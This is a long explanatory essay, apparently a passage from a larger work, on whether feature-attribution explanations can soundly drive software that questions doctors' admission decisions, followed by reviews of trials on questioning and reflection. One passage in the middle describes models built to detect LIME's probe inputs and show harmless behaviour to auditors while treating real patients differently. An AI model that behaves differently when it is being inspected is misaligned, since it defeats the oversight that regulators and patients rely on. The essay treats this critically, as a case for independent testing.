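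Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether explanation methods can show how a model responds to a feature, using eight datasets and ten neural networks for each. SHAP and a related method were close to guessing, both at inferring whether raising a feature would raise the output and at inferring whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. LIME and gradients could do better on simple tables of data, but no method did better on images. All the models were neural networks, so a hospital using a random forest can't assume the same result.

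An attribution of 1.1 is therefore still a correct share of the difference between this patient's output and the average. But for a flexible model, the attribution doesn't guarantee that a healthier saturation reading would move the same patient's output away from admission. Someone who asks the doctor about the saturation is probably assuming that it would.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times. This is easy for a single reading such as oxygen saturation. The software tries each whole percentage from 88% to 98%, keeps everything else fixed, and compares the eleven outputs. If the output doesn't fall as the saturation improves, the software should drop the question. Trying the whole range also avoids having to choose one "normal" value to substitute for the reading. But the altered patients can still be unrealistic, and a rerun changes only one feature when several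 would change together in a real patient.

### Two features that carry the same information

When a patient's lungs are failing, oxygen saturation usually falls and breathing speeds up. Each reading partly predicts the other, so a model can put more weight on either one and do about equally well.

In the invented case, the saturation adds 1.1 to the output and the breathing rate adds 0.6, for a combined 1.7. If the hospital retrains the model and gets weights of −0.17 per percentage point and 0.17 per breath, the contributions become about 0.7 and 1.0. For the same patient, the total output is still 0.8 and the probability is still 0.69, but the leading question is now about the breathing rate.

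| Model | Saturation | Breathing rate | Probability if saturation is reset | Probability if breathing rate is reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +1.1 | +0.6 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Retrained | +0.7 | +1.0 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

The breathing rate alone now reverses the model's decision at a threshold of 0.5, and the saturation no longer does. Rerunning the model wouldn't reveal a problem, because each explanation is faithful to its own model. The two models differ noticeably only for patients whose readings don't move together, and the training data may contain few such patients.

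Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found that feature rankings were unstable under retraining in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also prove that when features are strongly related, no ranking can match the model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in a definite order. This is because one fixed ranking can't match two equally good models that rank a pair of features in opposite orders.

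Caraker and colleagues are independent researchers, and their paper is a preprint that wrongly describes Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as proving that completeness and linearity can't coexist. The 68% figure also refers to the overall importance of features in a model, not to their ranking for a single case. The finding is still a good reason to retrain the admission model a few times before use and see whether the question changes.

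The checks did well on the reported data. A comparison of five retrained models tracked the instability closely on nine of the ten datasets that had unstable pairs of features. A quicker screen needs only one model, but it works only for models built from decision trees. Of the pairs it flagged, 94% were unstable, though that figure comes from a single breast-cancer dataset. Averaging the attributions of at least 25 models reduced reversals to below 1%, but this method reports ties between features that carry the same information.

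An explanation averaged over 25 models no longer describes the one model that disagreed with the doctor. That is a serious defect for a regulator who wants to know why the software behaved as it did. But a feature ranking that depends on a random seed is not a fact about patients, so averaging may be an advantage when the aim is to question the doctor.

A simpler remedy is to treat the two readings as one feature. Their joint contribution is 1.7 in both models, much larger than the contribution of age. The question becomes "What part did the patient's breathing, with a saturation of 91% and a rate of 24, play in your decision?" This is a little longer, but it doesn't depend on which of two equally good models the hospital installed.

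### When someone prefers a particular explanation

An explanation can be misleading by design. Galinkin describes models built to produce pleasing explanations that reveal little about how the models work. Such a model can detect the unrealistic copies that LIME creates and give harmless-looking outputs for those, while treating real people differently.

A manufacturer who wanted fewer questions about oxygen could legitimately use the lung-clinic patients as the reference group, and every number would be correct. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, by Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), argues that the freedom to choose in this way makes explanations useless, or even harmful, where the provider and the recipient have opposing interests, as when a bank must explain why it refused a loan. The paper contrasts this with cooperative settings, where everyone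 wants the best system. These include debugging models and, "to a degree", medical diagnosis.

The qualification matters for the admission software. The doctor and the developer both want patients to get the right care, but a hospital with empty beds or an insurer that pays for admissions may also have other interests. Bordt and colleagues include bail and sentencing in their examples of adversarial settings, so software that questions a judge would start from a worse position than software that questions a doctor.

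The best protection is to fix the method, the reference group and the rule for choosing questions before use, and to let someone outside the company run the model. Checking that the explanations are consistent with the outputs isn't enough, because a carefully chosen explanation can pass that check. Bordt and colleagues think an examiner with enough access to run the model would usually do better to test its decisions directly. In a hospital, this could mean counting how often the questions favour admission, and checking whether the rate changes when beds are empty.

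### A faithful explanation of a bad reason

Even if the explanation is faithful and the model did give the breathing rate a weight of 0.6, the doctor should care only if fast breathing warrants that much weight.

A flagged feature may be a proxy, meaning that it predicts the outcome because it is associated with something else. Suppose nurses count breaths carefully only when a patient looks ill, and otherwise write down 16. Any other number then shows that a nurse was worried, and the model learns to predict admission from that worry. If the software flags the 24 breaths, the doctor may count again and get 18. The doctor would reasonably conclude that the objection no longer applies, even though the nurse is still worried and nobody has asked why.

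No computation on the model will expose this, because the model uses the number as the explanation describes. Someone has to find out how the hospital collects its data. It can help to train a second model only on whether each reading was taken, not on its value. If that model predicts admission nearly as well as the original, much of the information is in the decision to measure.

Readers also tend to treat attributions as causal effects. Sarpong and Commey collect typical claims from published applied papers, such as that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution, or that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. They conclude that no standard method supports such claims without strong extra assumptions. Reading an attribution as a causal effect requires a separate, explicit causal model.

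A feature can support a question to the expert even if it doesn't cause the outcome. Low oxygen saturation can be good evidence that a patient needs a bed without being the reason they need one, just as a falling barometer is evidence of rain but doesn't cause it. Mistaking the feature for a cause becomes dangerous when someone tries to change the feature, for example by using an oxygen mask that improves the reading but not the patient's lungs.

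### Patients unlike those in the training data

A model that is right about a feature in general can still be wrong about it for unusual patients. If the probe slips and reads 70%, the logistic regression adds 0.26 × 25.2, or about 6.6, to the log-odds for the saturation alone, and the probability of admission rises above 0.99. The model applies the same slope to this reading even though such readings were very rare in its training data. The attribution is very large and perfectly faithful to the model, but if the patient is chatting with the nurse, a slipped probe is the most likely explanation for the low reading.

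Checking whether each reading falls within the usual range catches the 70% but misses odd combinations. A better test takes account of how features vary together. For two features it computes

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²),

where a and b are the patient's distances from the two averages in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between the features. Let saturation have a standard deviation of 2 points and breathing one of 3 breaths, with a correlation of −0.7. The invented patient has a = −2.1 and b = 2, so D² is 5.0. If the readings roughly follow a bell curve, about one patient in 12 is at least this unusual.

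Another patient with the same saturation takes 12 breaths a minute. Each reading is about as far from its average as before, but D² is now 28, which should occur about once in a million patients. Slow breathing with low oxygen can mean that a drug is suppressing the patient's breathing, but the logistic regression lowers the probability of admission because of the slow breathing. A doctor who admitted this patient would be asked about the slow breathing as though it were a reason to send them home.

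When D² is very large, the software should not raise the disagreement and should instead report that the model's training data included few such patients. It can apply the same test to LIME's copies and discard the impossible ones. But the test uses only recorded features, so a patient with chronic lung disease can look typical of people whose saturation has just dropped.

### Labels that record past practice

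The doctor is deciding whether this patient would be better off admitted tonight. The model predicts whatever label its builders chose. Whether a patient needs admission is hard to observe, but the hospital's database records whom it admitted, so builders will be tempted to use that as the label.

Suppose the ward used to keep most patients with a saturation below 92% overnight out of habit. It admitted 80% of those patients and 35% of the rest, but only 50% of the patients with low readings and 30% of the others received treatment they couldn't have had at home. A low reading adds 2.0 to the log-odds in a model trained on admissions and 0.85 in one trained on treatment. So more than half of the low reading's apparent weight against the doctor's decision comes from the old habit.

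The question could still be worth asking, because a doctor may want to know that colleagues would have admitted the patient. But this second opinion is based on the ward's past habit, and doctors who have stopped following that habit will face it most often. The questions can also reinforce the habit, because if they persuade doctors to admit more patients with low readings, those admissions become the labels for the next version of the model.

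The hospital can check for this by writing down what the label records and comparing it with what the doctor is deciding. If the two differ, it can ask clinicians to review a sample of past admissions and judge which patients needed the bed. Reviewers have habits too, so it helps to hide the first doctor's decision from them. The label's time span also matters, because a prediction that a patient will be admitted at some point in the next month doesn't contradict a doctor's judgment that the patient is safe tonight.

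### Rebutting and undercutting

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of evidence against a belief. A rebutting defeater is evidence for the contrary conclusion, while an undercutting defeater is evidence that a reason doesn't support its conclusion. Suppose a doctor thinks the patient can go home partly because there is no fever. The low saturation rebuts that decision because it points towards admission, but it doesn't make the absence of fever any less reassuring. If the patient took paracetamol an hour ago, that undercuts the doctor's reason because the normal temperature no longer shows much, but it isn't itself a reason to admit the patient.

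Attributions supply only rebutting evidence. An opposing feature pushed the model's output away from the doctor's conclusion, but its attribution doesn't show whether one of the doctor's own reasons fails to support that conclusion. To find the paracetamol, the software would have to check the medication record.

The doctor can use undercutting defeaters too. "91% is normal for this patient" shows that a reading that would be worrying in most people isn't worrying here, though it doesn't show that the patient is well. An expert's extra information usually works this way. The model's explanation is faithful and its use of the feature is sound on average, but one additional fact means that the feature doesn't support the model's decision for this patient.

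*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, by Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), applies the distinction to people who trust a system too much. It focuses mainly on "strong" automation bias, in which someone follows a system despite knowing of evidence against its output. Building on a framework by Veluwenkamp and Buijsman, Jovchevski and colleagues propose that the system should display defeaters of its own recommendations. If the system diagnoses condition A from a scan, a rebutting defeater might show laboratory values that fit condition B better, while an undercutting one would give reason to doubt the data or the processing. They consider rebutting defeaters better suited to countering automation bias, and warn that too many defeaters would overload people or become a formality.

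Their defeaters target the system's recommendation, whereas an opposing feature targets the expert's decision. That probably reverses which kind of defeater is more useful. A doctor about to accept a wrong diagnosis needs to see contrary evidence, but one who already disagrees with the model is getting contrary evidence from the software and needs to know whether it is any good. So the software should look for undercutting defeaters of its own objection before it questions the doctor. If the saturation reading is three hours old, the software can suggest a new measurement and wait for the result before questioning the decision.

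### Whether a question needs less faithfulness than an assertion

One might reply that all this is too strict for a question. As long as the record says 91%, the question "What part did the saturation of 91% play in your decision?" can't be false, even if the statement "The patient needs a bed because the saturation is 91%" is. Jovchevski and colleagues make a similar point when they defend reflection machines against the charge that people will trust them too much. They say that these systems don't output facts, and that the systems' questions need only be relevant and appropriate to the conversation.

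Even a neutrally worded question can mislead the doctor through the reading it asks about. The software picked one reading out of five, and the doctor will assume that reading was chosen for a reason. If the explanation was unfaithful to the model, the only question directs the doctor to the oxygen saturation, and the doctor never reconsiders the breathing rate. A question about a random reading from the chart would have worked as well and cost less to build.

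A question can tolerate some errors in the attributions behind it. It doesn't matter whether the saturation's attribution is 1.1 or 0.9, because the doctor never sees the number. Putting two closely related features in the wrong order is a moderate problem, since a doctor who rechecks one will probably look at the other. A wrong sign is much worse, because the software would then ask about something that had supported the doctor all along. So a question needs the right sign and roughly the right order, while a displayed attribution also needs the right size. A leading question with "despite" in it makes an assertion, so it needs as much evidence as any other assertion.

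More is at stake if the hospital uses the doctor's reply to change the model. If an unfaithful explanation flags a feature and the doctor marks it as irrelevant, the maintainers may try to correct a problem the model doesn't have.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) makes a more general case from the philosophy of science. It accepts that explanations made after training are only approximations, but argues that they can still produce knowledge if researchers use them as sources of hypotheses and test those hypotheses against the world. Its example is a study of pancreatic tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. Explanations of an image model suggested that the clusters of hormone-producing cells lay closer to fat cells in diabetic patients. The researchers then measured the distances in micrometres and found that the difference held up in a statistical test that allowed for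 age, sex and body mass index.

Among the critics Oh answers, Cynthia Rudin objects that such explanations don't show how the model really works, and Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues warn that they create false hope in medicine. Oh replies that science has always used deliberate simplifications, and that human experts also give tidy accounts of judgments they can't fully inspect. He concedes that his case rests mainly on one study and that he has no measure of how approximate an explanation can be before it stops being useful.

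The admission question fits this defence fairly well. The explanation suggests that the doctor may have overlooked the saturation, and asking the doctor tests this hypothesis. It also suggests that the reading may be wrong, which a second measurement can settle within a minute. But neither the doctor's answer nor a single patient's recovery can confirm a third hypothesis, that the doctor gives the reading too little weight. The diabetes researchers had many tissue samples and time to analyse them, while the doctor has only one patient.

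Rudin's objection also suggests that if a logistic regression with five features predicts about as well as a random forest, the hospital can simply use the regression and read the attributions from its weights. This avoids the problems of random copies and impossible patients, but not those of proxies, related features and badly chosen labels.

### Running the checks

Some checks should run while the software is being prepared, and others have to run while the doctor waits. The table gives a reasonable way to divide them and what to do when a check fails.

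| Check | When to run it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat LIME with new copies and a different σ | Every case | Use more copies, or treat the leading features as tied |
| Rerun the model across the feature's range | Every case | Drop the feature |
| Measure the distance from past patients | Every case | Ask nothing, and report an unfamiliar case |
| Compare with a second method or reference group | Before use | Find out whether the methods measure different things, then rerun the model |
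| Retrain the model several times | Before use | Combine the features that swap places |
| Compare the label with the expert's decision | Before use | Choose another label, or retrain on reviewed cases |
| Find out how staff record each feature | Before use | Exclude the feature from questions |

Besides taking computing time, checks can block good questions. If each of the three checks that run for every case wrongly blocks 5% of good questions, independently of the others, about 14% of good questions never reach the doctor. A hospital that adds more checks after every embarrassing question could end up with software that rarely raises one, so it should count the questions its checks block as well as those they let through.

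Neither Caraker and colleagues nor Mihaila and colleagues report results from software that questions experts, so a hospital would have to test its own checks. Krishna and colleagues point out that explanations are hard to grade because the true importance of features is usually unknown. But the hospital can build a model whose workings it knows. It could write a formula that ignores the patient's age and contains one deliberate trap, such as a sharp drop in the output at a saturation of 94%. It could then run the whole procedure to choose questions for a thousand past patients. Any question about age would certainly be a mistake, as would any question about a reading that supported the doctor.

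## Testing whether the questions improve decisions

Even a question about exactly the right feature can do harm if it leads a doctor to abandon a good decision. Anyone testing the method therefore has to count how often doctors switch from a bad decision to a good one and how often they do the reverse.

### Counting the switches

In the earlier example, the doctor is 85% accurate, the model is 80% accurate, and their errors are independent. They disagree on about 290 of 1,000 patients, with the doctor right in about 170 of those cases and the model in about 120. If questioning leads the doctor to switch in 40% of the cases where the doctor was wrong and 20% of those where the doctor was right, the doctor corrects 48 wrong decisions and reverses 34 correct ones, raising the doctor's accuracy from 85.0% to 86.4%.

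If w is the switch rate when the doctor is wrong and r is the rate when the doctor is right, the net gain is

120w − 170r,

which is positive only if w is more than 170/120, or 1.42, times r. At half a minute each, the 290 questions take nearly two and a half hours, so each of the 14 extra correct decisions costs about ten minutes. That is cheap for a decision about a hospital bed, but the margin is thin. If r were 30% instead of 20%, the doctor would spoil 51 decisions and correct 48.

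The break-even ratio depends on how good the model is and on how often it shares the doctor's errors.

| 1,000 cases | Only the model is right | Only the expert is right | Break-even w/r | Net gain if w = 40%, r = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 85%, model 80%, independent errors | 120 | 170 | 1.42 | +14 |
| Expert 85%, model 80%, both wrong in 80 cases | 70 | 120 | 1.71 | +4 |
| Expert 85%, model 90%, independent errors | 135 | 85 | 0.63 | +37 |
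| Expert 50%, model 50%, independent errors | 250 | 250 | 1.00 | +50 |

With the 90% model, a doctor who switched at random after some of the questions would become more accurate, so higher accuracy with that model doesn't show that anyone reflected. Researchers should therefore report w and r separately. If w is well above r, doctors changed their bad decisions more readily than their good ones. Even this might have little to do with the questions' content, since doctors who are wrong are often less sure and may reconsider after any interruption.

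The last row matches the difficult applicants in Ma and colleagues' deliberation study, where discussion improves decisions overall as soon as w exceeds r. Its success in that study is weaker evidence that it would help on a ward where w has to be 1.42 times r.

The count also gives all mistakes equal weight, as a single accuracy figure would, and this hides how the value of questioning depends on whether the doctor is admitting the patient or sending them home. If a missed admission is three times as bad as an unneeded one, and the split of 170 to 120 is the same for both decisions, questioning doctors who are sending patients home is worthwhile once w exceeds 0.47 times r. For doctors who are admitting patients, w must exceed 4.25 times r.

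Asking questions after agreements helps to hide the model's output, but it can also lead doctors to change correct decisions. If questions follow 290 of the 710 agreements, about 278 of those decisions are correct and 12 are wrong. If doctors change 5% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, they spoil 14 decisions and correct 5, and the total gain falls from 14 decisions to 5.

### Experiments with a model's advice

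Most of the older experiments studied people who accepted wrong advice rather than people who disagreed with it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacing the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. On those meals, participants who worked alone picked the right ingredient to remove 49% of the time, compared with 8% for participants who saw the suggestion with an explanation.

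Other participants used interfaces with a "cognitive forcing function", which makes people think before they accept an answer. Some had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, some had to click to see it, and some decided first and could then revise. When the suggestion was wrong, these participants picked the right ingredient 27% of the time and followed the suggestion 48% of the time, compared with 64% for participants given a plain explanation. The three designs did not differ significantly, so deciding first showed no special advantage.

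Forcing made no difference over all the meals. People picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% with plain explanations. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that when the suggestion was right, people picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and about 72% without it. This loss offset the gain from forcing when the suggestion was wrong. The veterinary radiologists who decided before seeing a model's output showed a similar trade-off.

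Buçinca and colleagues studied laypeople and did not question them about their decisions. But experts also accept wrong advice, and Fischer and colleagues cite several studies of this, including one on mammography. Kim, Vaughan and Liao (2025) summarise earlier work as suggesting that in many settings the mere presence of an explanation raises trust and reliance, whether or not this is warranted. This is a reason to suspect that experts would trust a statement from the software about the oxygen reading more than they should.

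The best-known experiment on questions is by Danry and colleagues. About 200 participants judged whether statements were logically valid. Some got an ordinary causal explanation from an AI, some got the explanation rephrased as a question, and some got no feedback. Those who got questions were better than both other groups at spotting flawed statements. According to the project's web page, MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, the questions also made people want to check other sources.

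This experiment is good evidence that the form of a question can matter, but its task was quite different from a doctor's. Participants looked for a flaw in somebody else's statement and had all the information they needed, while a doctor has to question their own decision and may need a fact that is not on the screen. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of advice for designers, cites the experiment when recommending questions, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with the system's actual users.

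Devil's-advocate systems come closer in one respect, because they respond to a decision the person has already made. In Chiang and colleagues' 2024 version, the AI presents evidence against the person's initial decision, whatever it is. This reveals nothing about what a model would have recommended, which solves the problem of the hidden recommendation. But the system objects to correct decisions as readily as to wrong ones. For the expert who is right 85% of the time, the break-even ratio becomes 850/150, or 5.67, because the system challenges 850 correct decisions along with 150 wrong ones. Asking only when a model disagrees lowers that ratio to 1.42, which is the main statistical argument for involving a model.

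The closest experiment so far is Tian, Amin and Yin's (2026) *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, in which online participants predicted house prices. The system first asks which facts about the house support the person's price. A model trained on house prices then tests that argument with counterfactuals to find missing information, unreliable evidence and conflicts. The system asks the person about these flaws without revealing the model's own decision. It can also suggest corrections or show relevant patterns from the training data.

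This reduced overreliance compared with more traditional support. But it also increased under-reliance (rejecting a model's output when it is right), and participants found it more demanding. In the accounting above, less overreliance lowers r and more under-reliance lowers w. Whether decisions improve then depends on how often the model is right, so such a result can't show whether they improved without the full count.

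Overreliance fell mostly among participants who knew the housing market better, were very familiar with AI or had more education. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to question experts. But the participants were not professionals, and the system looked for flaws in an argument instead of waiting for a disagreement. It also combined questions with suggested corrections, so the comparison can't show how much the questions contributed.

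Tian and colleagues also review "hypothesis-driven" systems, which show evidence for and against several options and recommend none. A 2024 study by Le and colleagues found that these systems reduce overreliance. Such a system would show the doctor the low saturation and the absence of fever together. Weighing them would take the doctor longer than answering one question, but the display wouldn't single out the evidence against the doctor's judgment.

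### Reflection without a model

Medical educators have tested a similar idea for longer. In guided reflection, a doctor or student writes down a first diagnosis, finds details of the case that support or count against it, does the same for some alternatives, and then chooses. The person has to find the opposing evidence, whereas a local explanation would supply it.

Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth (2019), in *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, reviewed 44 studies with 4,380 medical professionals. Their meta-analysis found that guided reflection had a modest but useful effect, with an effect size of 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52). If the unit is the standard deviation, as is usual, a typical person who reflected did better than about 65% of those who did not. Methodological problems kept them from pooling the results for any strategy other than reflection. Mamede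 and Schmidt (2017), in *Reflection in Medical Diagnosis*, report more mixed results, with some studies finding an improvement and others finding that reflection adds nothing.

One of the studies that found no effect also counted switches. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, gave 186 students four written cases. A control group wrote down their first impressions. The others had to find evidence for and against their diagnosis and then consider either two or six alternatives. The control group was right 47% of the time, and the two reflecting groups were right 42% and 41% of the time, a difference that chance could easily explain.

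Students who reflected changed their diagnosis in 70 cases, 30 from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong. About 47% of their first diagnoses were correct. They therefore corrected roughly 14% of the wrong ones (w) and abandoned roughly 21% of the correct ones (r), so the ratio of w to r is about 0.67. They needed a ratio of only 0.89 to break even because they were wrong so often at first. With only 70 changes, the shortfall could be due to chance.

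In both reflecting groups, students listed the correct diagnosis in 70% or more of the cases but made it their final choice in just over 40%. They evidently found it easier to think of something relevant than to give it the right weight. A question about an oxygen reading could fail in the same way. The doctor might look at the 91%, agree that it matters, and still weigh it wrongly.

The effect may depend on experience. Lambe and colleagues suggest that novices already reason analytically, so telling them to do so adds little. They also note that their cases were hard but not complex, and that earlier studies found benefits mainly for complex cases. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes an experiment in which deliberation made residents (doctors in specialty training) more accurate on complex cases and students less accurate. It is unclear whether the residents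 improved because their reasoning was less biased or just because they had more time.

All of these findings concern people who reflect on their own, without a model. They make it plausible that a doctor can improve a decision by going over the evidence again. They also show that careful reconsideration can make a decision worse, which is easy to forget when designing a system that makes people reconsider.

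### When the software keeps asking

Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, analysed the transcripts of a randomised trial in which young adults thought about their careers for four days. One group talked to a conversational program built on the language model GPT-4o, and the other answered nearly the same questions in a written survey. In the larger of the trial's two studies, the people who talked to the program ended slightly less committed to their plans and slightly more doubtful.

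The survey contained one request for each decision, but the agent almost always asked again when a participant hesitated. Just over half of these repeated demands led to a commitment, though participants worded those commitments less firmly than any others. Among the 107 participants with complete data, those who received one standard deviation more demands to decide reported, on average, a quarter of a standard deviation more doubt afterwards, after adjusting for their initial doubt.

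This was the only one of 32 such associations that remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and it doesn't show that the demands caused the doubt. Indecisive people gave the agent more occasions to ask again, so their indecision could explain both the demands and the doubt. In the trial's smaller study, the association was in the same direction but was not significant.

Researchers can't mark a career choice as right or wrong, and the agent did not use a prediction to disagree with anyone, so the finding is not direct evidence on whether questions correct mistakes. It does support asking about a feature only once and treating the doctor's answer as final. It also shows that a plain form can do at least as well as a conversation while using far fewer resources.

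### The missing trial

A convincing trial would have experts make their own decisions first and would then vary only what they see next. It would use five arms to distinguish between the possible explanations for any improvement.

| Arm | What the doctor sees after deciding | What a comparison with the arm above would measure |
|---|---|---|
| No question | A button to confirm or change the decision | |
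| General question | "Are you sure?" | The effect of being interrupted |
| Random feature | "What part did having a carer play in your decision?" | The effect of thinking about one fact |
| Opposing feature | "What part did the oxygen saturation of 91% play in your decision?" | The value of the local explanation |
| Statement | "The oxygen saturation is 91%." | The effect of asking instead of telling |

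The most important comparison is between asking about a random feature and asking about an opposing one. If doctors do equally well with both, the hospital doesn't need the explanation method or its checks. Random selection should exclude the feature that the procedure would have chosen. For the invented patient, two of the remaining four features also oppose the doctor, so the comparison would somewhat understate the value of the explanation. The statement has to contain only what the question contains, because adding "which points towards admission" would make it a test of a recommendation.

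An arm in which doctors see the 0.69 itself would be worth adding. If the questions don't improve decisions more than showing the number does, the hospital could simply show the number, though doctors would then need some other protection against overreliance.

The researchers also need a standard for the right decision that doesn't come from the model. Counting how often doctors agree with the model would reward deference. Past admissions are also a poor standard, just as they are poor training labels. Instead, a panel of clinicians could judge each case using what happened over the following days, without seeing the model's output or the first doctor's decision.

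On a real ward, the decision affects the evidence about whether it was right. If a patient does well after admission, the panel can't always tell whether they needed the treatment or would have been fine at home. The trial could therefore begin with records of past patients, where every arm faces the same cases and the panel has already judged them. But the doctors would then miss what they learn from seeing the patient, such as whether the patient can walk across the room without getting breathless. That information is a large part of why a doctor can be right when the model is wrong. Without it, doctors would give up correct decisions more easily, so r would probably be higher in such a study than on the ward. The trial would still need a second stage with real patients.

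The test needs a large sample. Suppose that a question about an opposing feature makes doctors switch 40% of the time when they are wrong and 20% of the time when they are right, while a question about a random feature makes them switch 20% of the time in both cases. For every 100 disagreements, doctors then gain a net 4.8 correct decisions with the opposing feature and lose a net 3.4 with the random one. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% level, each arm needs about 550 disagreements, or about 1,900 patients. At three minutes a patient, five arms would take about 470 hours of doctors' time. The sample would actually have to be larger, because decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar.

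Those switch rates may also be optimistic. The veterinary radiologists changed only about 5% of the diagnoses that differed from the model's output. If doctors switched that rarely, but were still twice as likely to switch when wrong as when right, they would gain fewer than one correct decision per 100 disagreements. Detecting that gain would take about 5,400 disagreements per arm, even against a control group in which nobody switched.

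It seems better to assign each doctor to one arm than to mix the arms within a doctor's shift. A doctor who is asked a pointed question about oxygen in one case may check the oxygen in the next, whichever arm that case belongs to. However, assigning each doctor to one arm means the trial needs more doctors.

The researchers should also check that participants in each arm received the intended treatment. Nepal and colleagues found that the career agent challenged participants in only 1.2% of its turns, although its instructions asked for gentle challenges. In the trial's other study, where the instructions didn't mention challenges, the rate was 1.1%. If a language model words the questions, somebody has to read a sample of them, or the researchers could report the effects of questions that the model never asked.

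### Measures other than accuracy

Time is the simplest of these, and it should include the time doctors spend checking things because of a question. A two-minute repeat measurement takes longer than the question did, but it may provide all of the question's benefit.

Confidence can reveal effects that switches miss. One way to score it is

(confidence − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong, and lower scores are better. If a doctor who was 90% sure becomes 70% sure, the score improves from 0.81 to 0.49 when the decision was wrong and worsens from 0.01 to 0.09 when it was right. With the 80% model, the doctor is right in 59% of disagreements, so the average improves from 0.34 to 0.25 without a single switch. A less certain doctor might ask the carer to phone in the morning. Since "Are you sure?" could lower confidence just as well, this measure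 also needs the control arms.

Some researchers who study reflection have begun to examine how closely people's confidence matches their accuracy. Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019) did this with 61 medical students in dermatology, in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*. The doubt that Nepal and colleagues treat as a bad result could be a good one here if it falls mainly on wrong decisions.

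Engagement is harder to measure. Fischer and colleagues propose a questionnaire, with questions such as whether the system helped people to be aware of their assumptions. They adapted the items from scales used in education, and nobody has yet validated the questionnaire. They did not use it with the spine specialists because they were still developing it during the first interviews.

What people report about such systems may be unreliable. In the experiment with the meals, participants who liked and trusted the AI more did worse when its suggestions were wrong. A hospital that chose its questions by doctors' ratings could end up with the least useful ones. Reflection can also look impressive without leading to a decision. *Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026) tested two questioning agents on 128 people facing major life choices. The agent that adapted to each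 person's way of thinking drew out a broader mix of reasoning and got better ratings. But participants made no decision during the study, so it can't show whether the agent helped them choose better.

Doctors' actions after a question are probably a more reliable sign of engagement than their own reports. The software can log whether a doctor opened the earlier oxygen readings or asked for a new one. Colleagues who don't know which study arm a doctor was in can also rate the reasons the doctor recorded.

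The questions may not help everyone equally. Buçinca and colleagues grouped participants by "need for cognition", or how much they enjoy effortful thinking. When the suggestions were wrong, cognitive forcing helped both groups find the ingredient to remove, but only the group that enjoyed thinking more got significantly better at also finding the best replacement. In a trial with doctors, the questions might most help those who would have reconsidered anyway.

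### Whether the effects last

An effect measured in one afternoon can disappear within a month, either because doctors stop reading the questions or because they learn to answer them without thinking. The questions could also work but leave doctors dependent on them. In the month-long study *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake and discussed their judgments with an AI system. The discussions helped at the time but weakened participants' later ability to tell real from fake on their own. Similarly, a doctor who waits for the software to mention the oxygen reading could become worse at noticing it without help.

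Training studies give little assurance that reflecting on some patients makes people better at diagnosing later ones. In *Learning to diagnose accurately through virtual patients*, Fink, Heitzmann and colleagues (2021) had 121 medical students interview simulated patients with breathing problems. Two groups stopped during each practice case to answer nine questions about their diagnosis, and a third did not. The three groups were then equally accurate at diagnosing new patients. All three had also watched an expert's solution after each practice case, which may have taught them most of what there was to learn.

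The emergency-medicine review describes a more hopeful case. Hospital doctors used a guided tool to reflect on patients who had come back after discharge. They changed how they planned discharges, and readmissions within 30 days fell and stayed lower. The admission software is meant to achieve something similar. But these doctors were reviewing cases whose outcomes they knew, while the doctor with the 71-year-old patient has to decide before the outcome is known.

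A trial could test for dependence by switching the questions off after three months. If doctors have learned to compare an oxygen reading with the patient's usual level, they should keep most of the improvement. If they have come to rely on the software, they may do worse than doctors who never had it.

Every few weeks, the researchers could also show doctors a question and ask them to guess the model's decision. If the software asks equally often after agreements and disagreements, and the question reveals nothing about the model's output, doctors should be right about whether the model agreed with them only about half the time. If they are right 90% of the time, the questions are effectively recommendations, and any remaining gain in accuracy probably comes more from the model than from the doctors' reflection.
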